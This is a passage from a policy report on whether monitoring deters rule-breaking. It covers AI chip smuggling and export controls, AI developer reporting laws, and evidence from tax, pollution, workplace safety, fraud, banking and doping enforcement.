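Nobody can count the people who considered smuggling and decided against it, but resale prices offer a hint. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers could sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Part of this markup may be payment for the risk of prosecution, and the higher price would have put off some buyers. But scarcity would also raise the price, and nobody has separated the two effects.

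A period with little reported smuggling doesn't prove that penalties are deterring it, as the first year of the ban shows. Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but by early 2024 industry sources were telling him about large operations. BIS had extended the ban to more chips, so there was more to gain from smuggling, while the penalty was no less frightening. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in April 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. According to the *Financial Times*, smugglers brought over $1 billion worth of AI chips into China by July.

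### Renting instead of smuggling

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rented them in other countries, which seemed to be legal. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their newest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 in Japan.

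Renting instead of smuggling is displacement, but it may also be the best evidence that the ban deterred anyone. Large companies with foreign customers and investors have more to lose than a shell company, and several of them chose this expensive legal route. That would fit the theory's prediction that firms respond to modest risks. However, renting may also have been simpler than smuggling, regardless of the risk of punishment. And if a congressional committee is right that DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips, not every AI developer kept to the legal route.

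Monitoring may also have influenced where Chinese companies rented chips. American data centres could legally rent to them too, but Tan thinks the companies probably preferred third countries because US intelligence agencies can collect information more easily at home. If so, expecting to be watched changed where the companies trained their models without making them train less. Tan's explanation is plausible, although he acknowledges that there is little information about Chinese companies renting chips in the United States.

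### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make smuggling easier to detect. The first version gave manufacturers 180 days to add a way to verify where exported chips are. In July the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location checks. Industry groups called the proposal burdensome, and critics warned that foreign customers might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei to avoid American surveillance.

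In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the bill, although the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, but never in writing, that the company could track its chips. Nvidia did not confirm this.

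The Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last congressional leader whose approval it needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad.

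How much this raises the chance of detection will depend on which mechanism the department chooses. The options include signals from the chip, site inspections and statements by the company that owns the chip. An owner's statement would add little, since a smuggler can sign a false one. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March text calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't say they must be random. The copied serial numbers show why that matters. The March text also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, twice as long as the original proposal allowed.

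A separate bill would pay people to report smuggling. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, informants whose original information led to successful enforcement would receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, and BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. After passing the Senate, the bill still needed a House vote. An informant could receive $20 million to $60 million from a $200 million fine. That might be more than a warehouse manager earns from keeping quiet, so smugglers would have to worry that any accomplice could report them. Rewards do less against networks whose members all live in China, and informants are paid only if the authorities collect the fine.

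### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. Customers install a program on their servers that sends chip data to Nvidia, which can estimate each chip's location from network delays. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can also prove their identity cryptographically. The software runs on older Hopper chips, including the H100, but without this proof.

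Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software was at first voluntary, and the company presented it mainly as a tool for managing data centres. Later, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that gives them preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software to show BIS auditors where their chips are. Nvidia said it aimed to help combat smuggling and diversion (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

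The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reported that over 100,000 processors were covered. That is less than a quarter of the roughly 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had moved to China by the end of 2025. Even if each covered chip were as powerful as two and a half H100s, together they would amount to about 1% of the compute that manufacturers had sold by then. The figure also doesn't show whether the owners of the covered chips are the ones likely to smuggle.

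Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start. It also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties are. Losing access to future chips would be a powerful sanction against a cloud company, which cannot grow without them, but it would not deter a front company that exists for one large purchase. Smugglers can also leave the program off a chip they have diverted. A chip's failure to report would be suspicious only if Nvidia or BIS knew which chips should be reporting and followed up on those that were not.

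### The rule on remote access

A chip's location does not reveal who uses it. BIS addressed this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to keep foreign customers from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing in third countries.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule. Suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre also needs permission to start providing such a service later with chips it already has. The rule adds licence requirements for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, with an exception for companies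 based in the United States.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 H100s. At 40% efficiency, 750 H100s would take these times for different training runs:

| Size of run (operations) | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10^24 | 39 days |
| 10^25 | About 13 months |
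| 10^26 | Over 10 years |

A customer below the threshold therefore could not train a frontier model at one site in a reasonable time, but it could train a smaller model or modify an open-weight one. The rule counts data centres that share resources as one system, but a developer might rent computing power from several unconnected companies through different subsidiaries.

Finding such customers depends on know-your-customer checks. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters must keep records of a data centre's checks on who owns its customers, and must treat missing information as a warning sign. These records come from the data centre, which earns money from the customers, and BIS would still have to detect any false records.

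BIS now maintains that its restrictions have covered this kind of renting since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). But the agency had earlier advised that providing computing as a service was outside its export rules, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it had supported a bill to give it authority over such services. Companies that rented chips openly in those years had no reason to think a ban existed, so it cannot have deterred them. If a court later finds that BIS lacks the authority, the expected penalty will fall again.

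### Early signs of changed behaviour

The newest measures have had almost no time to work. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and the Chip Security Act is not yet in force. Any change in smuggling by the end of 2026 would be hard to attribute to these measures.

Companies that deal directly with Nvidia and the US government have reacted to the wider pressure. Nvidia has reportedly removed half of the Asian companies from its list of pre-approved buyers and told cloud companies to keep at least 51% of their computing services for customers outside China. Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended its contract in April 2026 and gave the capacity to another company. Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use. These steps deny chips to suspicious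 buyers, so they could reduce smuggling even if they don't deter smugglers.

Those who want the chips show less sign of having changed their behavior. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 480,000 H100 equivalents in 2025, three times as many as in 2024, even though newspapers had already described the trade in detail. The number of chips rose by only about two-thirds, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips. Smugglers who face the same risk for each box have a good reason to ship the most valuable chips.

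C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth only $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The group found the purchases partly through Chinese government records, so the buyers were apparently not worried enough about American enforcement to keep them out of official files.

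Epoch AI suggests that the disruption of several large smuggling operations may have reduced the flow of smuggled chips. The disruption may have deterred other smugglers, or it may only have removed a large share of the supply. If other smugglers were deterred, small shipments should fall as well as large ones, and dealers should charge a higher markup for the risk. If only the supply shrank, new networks should replace the old ones within a year or two.

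Displacement is likely to continue in either case. Before the rule appeared, Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent inside the United States, where supplying a data centre does not count as an export. Some might instead use Chinese chips, which American overseers cannot track. A successful crackdown on smuggled Nvidia chips could therefore leave those overseers knowing less about Chinese AI development.

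### What AI developers must report

Developers of large models face a different kind of monitoring, based mostly on self-reporting. The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training reaches 10^25 operations or the developer knows that it will. The developer must also assess the model's risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate the model itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

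California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that train with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, but it does not require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

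California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European fine is $600 million. Suppose such a company could save $10 million by leaving out a required step, but would lose that saving if punished. The Californian fine would deter it only if the chance of punishment were above 91%, whereas the European fine would do so at about 1.6%. The company would also worry about its reputation and about stricter laws, so the Californian fine probably understates its incentive to comply.

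Developers report their own compute and decide for themselves whether an event counts as an incident. Outsiders can still see when a company releases a model and check whether it published the required documents. They have no such public evidence of a model that the company trains in secret and uses only internally, so protecting employees who speak up is especially important.

All three laws are too new to show whether they deter anyone, and a low number of recorded violations would not prove that they do. An authority could learn more by comparing a sample of developers' reports with cloud companies' billing records for the same months. If it found no discrepancies in the first year, that would mean developers had reported accurately before they knew anyone would check.

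## Do firms in other industries break fewer rules when they are monitored?

AI developers tell regulators how much compute they used, much as self-employed people tell the tax office how much they earned. For employees, the tax office can check the wages they report against a separate report from their employers. According to the Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, Americans report wages and salaries with 99% accuracy. The misreporting rate is about 55% for income that nobody else reports in much detail, including some of what farmers, landlords and sole proprietors earn. Such income accounts for $179 billion, or 47%, of the tax that individuals were projected to understate in 2022, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*.

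These figures are projections from audits of the tax years 2014 to 2016. The contrast overstates what monitoring alone achieves, because US employers also withhold tax from wages before paying them, which is a form of denial. The IRS, the US tax agency, finds that compliance is higher when third parties report income and higher still when tax is withheld. People who intend to hide income may also prefer to be self-employed.

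### Reports from third parties

*Unwilling or unable to cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) gives better evidence, from an experiment on over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

The audits uncovered substantial evasion of self-reported income but almost none of income that third parties had reported. Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income, but neither changed how much third-party-reported income they declared. Kleven and colleagues conclude that most Danes comply because they are unable to cheat, since third parties report most of their income to the tax authority. The experiment randomised audits and letters but not third-party reporting, so the comparison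 between the two kinds of income is weaker evidence than the effect of the letters.

Dina Pomeranz found a similar pattern in two experiments with over 400,000 Chilean firms, described in *No Taxation without Information* (2015). Letters announcing closer monitoring had less effect on how firms reported sales that left a paper trail with another firm. This suggests the paper trail was already deterring tax evasion on those sales.

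Third-party reports can also lead firms to cheat elsewhere. In *Dodging the Taxman* (2017), Paul Carrillo, Pomeranz and Monica Singhal studied firms in Ecuador after the tax authority told them that their declared revenue was lower than other records showed. The firms corrected their revenue, but they also raised their declared costs, which were harder to check, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. The authority collected little more tax than before. Pollution can shift in a similar way. Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*, note that a factory can clean its exhaust by moving the pollutants into waste water or solid waste, which then need proper treatment.

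AI monitoring meets this condition only in part. Cloud companies can report on developers that rent chips from them, but Google and Meta would be reporting on themselves. A cloud company also has more reason to protect a customer than an employer has to protect an employee. An employer that understates wages pays more tax on its own profits, while a cloud company that reports a customer may lose that customer. Electricity suppliers are more neutral because they bill for every unit, but their records show less about what the chips were doing.

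The Ecuadorian result is a particular warning for AI, where chip-hours are much easier to verify than the purpose of a training run.

### Automatic measurement

Instruments can provide the information when no neutral third party has it. China automated its air-quality stations, whose readings had depended on local officials with an interest in reporting clean air. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Michael Greenstone and colleagues compared the readings just before and after each city made the change. The reported concentration of particles immediately rose 35% and stayed higher. The air could not have become that much dirtier overnight, so the earlier figures must have been too low.

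That reform kept officials honest, but the monitors inside the smokestacks of Chinese power plants are a closer comparison for companies. They measure emissions continuously, so there are no unmonitored days on which a plant could pollute more. Valerie Karplus, Shuang Zhang and Douglas Almond (2018) found that the readings fell by about 14% on average after China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide in July 2014, and satellite measurements broadly agreed. In the regions with the strictest limits, however, the monitors showed large reductions that did not appear in the satellite data. Some plants there may have falsified their readings, since they had the most to gain from doing so.

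For AI, this means automatic measurement is least reliable where a rule is expensive to obey. A chip's owner can tamper with the chip's readings, just as a power plant can tamper with the readings from its smokestack. Until tamper-resistant counters are available, an overseer could imitate the satellite check by comparing the chips' own readings with the electricity supplier's meter. A developer would then have to falsify both sets of figures consistently.

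### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses an auditor, who visits in three seasons to measure the pollution, and pays for the report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes rules that looked strict on paper. The state could strip a dishonest auditor of its certificate and cut off the water and electricity of a factory that submitted no audit. No audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

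The system still produced unreliable reports, as regulators, auditors and factories all agreed. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and some said they could buy one for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. For most factories, these prices were lower than what the measurements cost, so auditors presumably skipped some measurements. The regulator didn't trust the reports and hardly used them.

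The researchers took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and moved a random half of them to a new system with four changes:

- The regulator assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, which covered the real cost of measurement and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated some of the measurements without warning. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of being checked.
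- From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the agency's.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of these readings were only just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than implausibly low ones. The new system made such false reports 80% less likely. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

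The factories also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the normal variation in the readings. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest factories, which also faced the harshest penalties. The law and the penalties stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the prospect of the regulator receiving accurate reports deterred factories from polluting. But the experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues do have non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped.

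AI monitoring does not yet meet this condition. California's law requires no independent audit, and a future law that let each developer choose and pay its auditor would repeat Gujarat's mistake. Nvidia has a similar conflict of interest when it inspects its own customers for smuggling, since it may lose sales if it finds any. A government could instead charge developers a fee and use the money to pay auditors it assigns.

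Random assignment would still require several auditors competent to examine a large training run, and developers would have to trust all of them with commercial secrets. Repeating a measurement is also harder than in Gujarat, where the agency could return to the same chimney within a couple of weeks. Once a training run has finished, auditors can remeasure it only if the developer kept reliable records.

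### Which sites to inspect

More inspections may achieve little if they go to the wrong places. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a second experiment in India, in which researchers worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random, and compliance rose only slightly.

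The researchers attribute this to poor targeting. When the regulator used its own judgement, it might visit the factories it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year, while half of all factories received less than one visit a year. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than these chosen visits. In a model based on the experiment, inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. But the regulator had poor information about pollution, so better monitoring would have made its inspections more useful.

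The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) also has to choose which workplaces to inspect. According to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), it is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1% of them, even with help from the states.

Random visits have nevertheless improved safety. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that inspectors had not visited. Injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The 95% confidence intervals, which appear to be in logarithms, correspond to reductions of about 2% to 16% in injuries and 8% to 40% in costs. The study found no harm to employment, sales or the firms' survival.

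Despite its title, the study was not a fully randomised experiment. According to the Department of Labor's review of the evidence, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the original draw but were not selected, so they had to choose a comparison group themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip workplaces. The review rates the causal evidence as moderate.

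*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a later study of federal inspections, supports the result. It used an OSHA programme that allocated some inspections at random. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. The programme concentrated on workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Inspecting an ordinary workplace would therefore probably prevent fewer injuries. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect.

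Neither study shows how much of the improvement was due to deterrence. An inspector can also point out a hazard, such as a loose guardrail, that the employer had missed through carelessness. This kind of help would benefit an AI laboratory that had misunderstood a safety rule, but it would not discourage a developer that was breaking the rule deliberately.

Targeting inspections is less reliable when firms supply the data. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American think tank, published an account of OSHA records showing that targeting by injury rate sent inspectors to many fully compliant firms and missed dangerous ones that reported their injuries inaccurately. A malicious AI developer would similarly try to look ordinary.

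Suppose an overseer can inspect 100 of 1,000 data centres, ten of which hide a forbidden training run. Random visits would find one of the ten on average. If eight of the ten are among 200 sites that look suspicious, spending every visit on those 200 would find four on average, but a developer whose site looked ordinary would run no risk of inspection. Moving 20 visits to the 800 ordinary sites would give each of them a 2.5% chance of inspection and reduce the average number found to about 3.3. That chance is still far below the 20% needed to deter even the cautious firm in the earlier example. Random visits therefore leave no site completely safe, but the overseer still needs better signals that the developer can't fake.

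Known frontier developers are easier to monitor because there are few enough to inspect every one. Monitoring remains difficult for smaller companies and almost impossible for unregistered sites.

### What happens after a violation

Wayne Gray and Jay Shimshack reviewed research on environmental enforcement in 2011 and found that inspections and penalties consistently reduced later violations, including at other firms that learned of the enforcement. In an earlier study, Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) estimated that one additional fine on an American pulp or paper mill reduced violations at mills across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Enforcement actions without a fine had no detectable effect.

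This is consistent with the Gujarat experiment, in which pollution fell most where the regulator was most likely to punish. Hanna and Oliva also write that inspections without financial consequences may or may not reduce emissions. They mention education research in which much of the effect of monitoring programmes came from the incentives attached to the monitoring.

Regulators often punish repeat offenders more heavily. The US Environmental Protection Agency labels plants that keep breaking air-pollution rules high-priority violators and imposes high fines on them. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer modeled how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment under this system. They estimate that pollution damage would rise by 164% if the agency stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly but collected the same total in fines. The agency would have to collect about six times as much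 in fines to keep the damage constant without escalating penalties. These figures come from simulations, and nobody has tested them by abolishing the system.

Escalating penalties could deter an AI company that repeatedly files late or incomplete reports, but they offer little protection against a forbidden training run, since the first violation may produce the dangerous model.

Bad publicity can deter firms more cheaply than inspections. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces with serious violations. The policy applied to fines of at least $40,000, and the releases went to local media and trade publications (Safety+Health, *‘Regulation by Shaming’*). Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) uses this cutoff to compare what happened around firms fined just above it and just below it. Their violations were similar, but only the firms above the cutoff received the publicity.

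After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace, others substantially improved their compliance and had fewer injuries. JLC's *Study*, a trade press article, reports a 73% improvement in compliance. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the effect of one press release. He finds evidence that employers feared costly reactions from their workers, which would explain why publicity had such a large effect. In the American Economic Association's summary of the research, he cautions that weaker unions and the decline of local newspapers might reduce the effect.

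AI companies may be especially sensitive to such reactions, because experienced researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs. An overseer could use this at very little cost by publishing violations. But it can publish only the violations it detects, and publicity would not deter a criminal gang or a government laboratory whose staff can't leave.

The pulp and paper study suggests that companies learn how readily a regulator will impose fines by watching what happens to other companies. No authority has yet shown how readily it would impose the largest fines that the new AI laws allow.

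### Corporate crime and undetected fraud

Research on corporate crime in general is less encouraging. In *What Works?*, Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues (2016) combined the results of 58 studies and found little consistent evidence that laws or punishments deterred companies when used alone. Regular inspections combined with education had more support, and a mixture of measures seemed likely to work best.

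The review and the experiments can both be right, because the review covers a wider range of offences and includes many weaker studies. Authorities tend to inspect and punish firms they already suspect, so simply comparing these firms with others can make enforcement look useless or even harmful. Studies that use randomised inspections or fixed cutoffs avoid this problem, but they tend to measure compliance with one well-defined rule that has a visible result, such as a pollution limit, so the review may be a better guide to offences that companies can conceal.

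Accounting fraud shows how much monitored firms can conceal. Public companies in the United States have outside auditors, a dedicated regulator and investors who lose money if the accounts are false. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales tried to estimate how many frauds all of these monitors miss. They used the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited the bankrupt energy company Enron. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors and came under intense scrutiny.

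The method compares how often fraud came to light among former Andersen clients and among other companies. Suppose it came to light at 9% of the former Andersen clients and 3% of the others. If both groups were equally dishonest, and the extra scrutiny of Andersen's clients found every fraud, then normal scrutiny found one fraud in three. If the extra scrutiny missed some, the normal detection rate was even lower. The estimated rate would be too low if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies.

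The actual data also gave a detection rate of about one-third. Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year (95% confidence interval 7% to 14%). These companies have offices, investors and reputations to protect, just like the AI firms that monitoring is supposed to deter most easily, yet a substantial minority still take the risk. Public companies choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's factories did, which may partly explain the low detection rate.

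*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that no single watchdog uncovered most of the frauds. Employees, journalists and industry regulators were important, alongside auditors, investors and the securities regulator. For AI, this supports protecting employees who report violations, even if technical monitoring improves. It also suggests that a formal inspectorate should not expect to find most frauds by itself.

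### Frequent small violations and rare grave ones

Most of the violations in these studies are common, and each does limited harm. A 9% reduction in injuries is valuable because it spares many workers, but the same reduction would help little against a violation that must never happen. Suppose 20 developers each have a 5% chance of attempting a forbidden training run in a given year. The chance that at least one tries is 64%. If monitoring reduced each developer's chance by 9%, this would fall only to 61%. An 80% reduction, which the Gujarat reform achieved for false audit reports, would still leave an 18% chance.

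The studies also cover firms that the regulator already knows, such as factories on a pollution board's list and large public companies, which cannot easily hide. Someone planning malicious AI development would try to avoid the regulator's notice. The evidence therefore applies best to established AI companies that might understate their compute or skip a safety test, and hardly at all to groups that want to cause mass harm.

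AI might be easier to monitor than these industries in some respects. A large training run takes months and many chips, while a dangerous shortcut on a building site may take minutes. An overseer would also have far fewer frontier developers to watch than OSHA has workplaces. But having so few developers makes it harder to learn whether monitoring works. Suppose an overseer randomly chose 15 of 30 developers for close monitoring, and each unmonitored developer had a 10% chance of breaking a rule within a year. Even if monitoring stopped every violation in the first group, there would be about a 21% chance that nobody in the second group broke a rule either, and the experiment would show no difference after a year.

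An overseer could find out sooner whether monitoring deters violations by studying more frequent lapses, such as late or inaccurate compute reports, as tax and pollution researchers do. But the same developer might respond quite differently to monitoring when considering whether to hide a whole training run, because it would have much more to gain and would put much more effort into concealment.

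## Does monitoring deter criminals, cheats and states?

American banks neglected a duty to report large cash transactions for more than a decade, then began to comply within months of one prosecution. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires them to report any cash transaction above $10,000, so that investigators can follow money from drug trafficking and other crimes. Most banks that ignored this duty were avoiding paperwork. Their criminal customers, who wanted to launder money (make the proceeds of crime look like lawful income), responded differently and are a closer comparison for malicious AI developers.

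### Banks before and after 1985

Egan and Heim write that regulators did not enforce the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, which is nearly true. By the end of 1984, the Treasury had imposed civil penalties on only seven institutions, totaling about $800,000, according to *Bank Secrecy Act* (1986), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO.

Bank examiners also missed most serious violations. In 1981, GAO noted that examiners found fewer than 2% of institutions breaking the reporting rules, while Treasury and customs service studies suggested many transactions might be going unreported. A Treasury official told Congress in 1980 that serious violations were generally discovered through other investigations. According to GAO's *Federal Regulatory Agencies' Efforts To Ensure Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1985), bank regulators believed their resources were limited and put their other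 duties first.

On 7 February 1985 the First National Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to knowingly failing to report $1.22 billion in cash transactions with nine foreign banks. It paid $500,000, which the Los Angeles Times (1985) described as the largest fine yet for breaking currency law. The fine was only 0.04% of the unreported sum, but banks began filing far more reports. GAO gives these monthly figures:

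| Month | Cash reports received |
|---|---|
| Average month in 1984 | 59,000 |
| January 1985 | 68,000 |
| February 1985 | 63,000 |
| March 1985 | 76,000 |
| April 1985 | 127,000 |
| June 1985 | 160,000 |
| September 1985 | 196,000 |
| December 1985 | 255,000 |

The number of cash transfer reports later passed 270,000 a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banks quadrupled their reports of cash transfers* (1986). The Christian Science Monitor's *Bank of Boston reassures shareholders* reports that auditors at other banks re-examined their books, and that several major banks then admitted they had not fully complied. The Treasury opened 76 civil reviews in 1985, mostly of institutions that had come forward themselves, and fined eleven of them a total of $5.1 million. The largest fine was $2.25 million, for Crocker National Bank in San Francisco, which had failed to report $3.98 billion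 (The Christian Science Monitor's *US turns closer scrutiny on banks in money laundering*).

GAO did not test whether enforcement caused the increase in reports, although Treasury and tax officials were sure that it did. The timing supports them, since Americans can't have doubled their large cash transactions between February and April. Some of the extra reports may have been unnecessary, filed by nervous banks. Examiners had not become better at finding violations by then, because the Treasury only began revising their procedures in June. The banks must have come to expect worse consequences if they were caught.

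This success overwhelmed the data centre that processed the reports. It could handle about 60,000 a month, and its backlog grew from 196,000 in January 1985 to 1.3 million in March 1986. Investigators who searched the database that month found no cash reports received after October 1985. An AI overseer could similarly persuade every cloud company to report its large customers and then have too few analysts to read the reports.

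Enforcement later slackened. GAO found in a 1992 follow-up that regulators had referred 26 cases to the Treasury for possible civil penalties in 1991, down from 136 in 1986. The Treasury office had received 585 referrals since 1985 and recommended penalties in 49 (about 8%). Cases took an average of 1.8 years to close. Referrals may have fallen because banks became more honest or because regulators became less attentive. In the inspection game, these two changes go together, because an overseer relaxes when violations become rare.

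### How criminals adapted

When banks started filing reports, many launderers kept using them but turned to "structuring", which the Department of Justice (2018) describes as making a series of transactions below $10,000 to avoid a report. Somebody with $45,000 in cash might make five deposits of $9,000 at different branches. One federal appeals court upheld convictions for structuring and two others overturned them, before Congress made it a crime in 1986.

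Egan and Heim expect developers to split AI projects in the same way, but a training run is much harder to split than cash. Five deposits of $9,000 are worth as much as one of $45,000, whereas chips in five unconnected accounts can't efficiently train one model unless distributed training improves.

Estimates of how much criminal money the authorities recover are discouraging:

- Interpol and the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimate that authorities confiscate less than 1% of criminal proceeds, according to The Royal Gazette, a Bermudian newspaper. RUSI's *Igniting Global Asset Recovery* cites a similar figure for illicit financial flows but calls it outdated.
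- The European Union's police agency, Europol, compared seizures with the estimated revenue of nine criminal markets, which was between €92 billion and €188 billion a year. This put the share seized between 2.2% and 4.4%. According to Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion*, Europol considered even the larger revenue figure too low, so the true share is probably smaller.
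- European seizures rose from about €2.4 billion a year in the early 2010s to €4.1 billion in 2020 and 2021. Even so, ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reports an estimate by Europol's director that authorities confiscate less than 2% of criminal proceeds.

More than 80% of jurisdictions recover assets with low or moderate effectiveness, according to FATF (2025), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering.

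These percentages are not detection probabilities, because police may imprison a launderer without finding the money, and a bank may turn away a suspicious customer without anyone seizing anything. The figures also don't show how much crime would occur without the rules. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the Act has not appreciably reduced crime. The recovery figures are consistent with this but can't prove it. They do show that the average criminal organisation loses little of its income to confiscation, and Europol (2020) described economic and financial crime as offering high profits at a relatively low risk of discovery.

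Compliance is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. For AI, the banking record suggests that substantial fines could make cloud companies check and report their customers, but it gives much less reason to expect customers with bad intentions to give up.

### Doping tests and anonymous surveys

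Few people are monitored as closely as elite athletes. They give urine and blood samples, and many must tell testers where they will be each day so they can be tested without notice. A first deliberate offence now normally brings a four-year ban. Because researchers can ask athletes anonymously whether they dope, doping is one of the few fields where they can compare detected violations with an estimate of all violations.

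Rolf Ulrich and colleagues (2018) surveyed 2,167 athletes at two competitions in 2011, the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar, using a method that protects athletes who admit to doping. For example, a random third of athletes might answer a harmless question, to which half would say yes, while the others answer whether they doped in the past year. Only the athletes know which question they are answering, so no single "yes" is an admission. If 46% of all the answers are "yes", the harmless question accounts for about 17 percentage points. The other 29 points come from the two-thirds who answered the doping question, so about 44% of them doped.

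The survey's estimates were 44% at the World Championships and 57% at the Pan-Arab Games. Only 0.5% and 3.6% of laboratory tests at the same events were positive.

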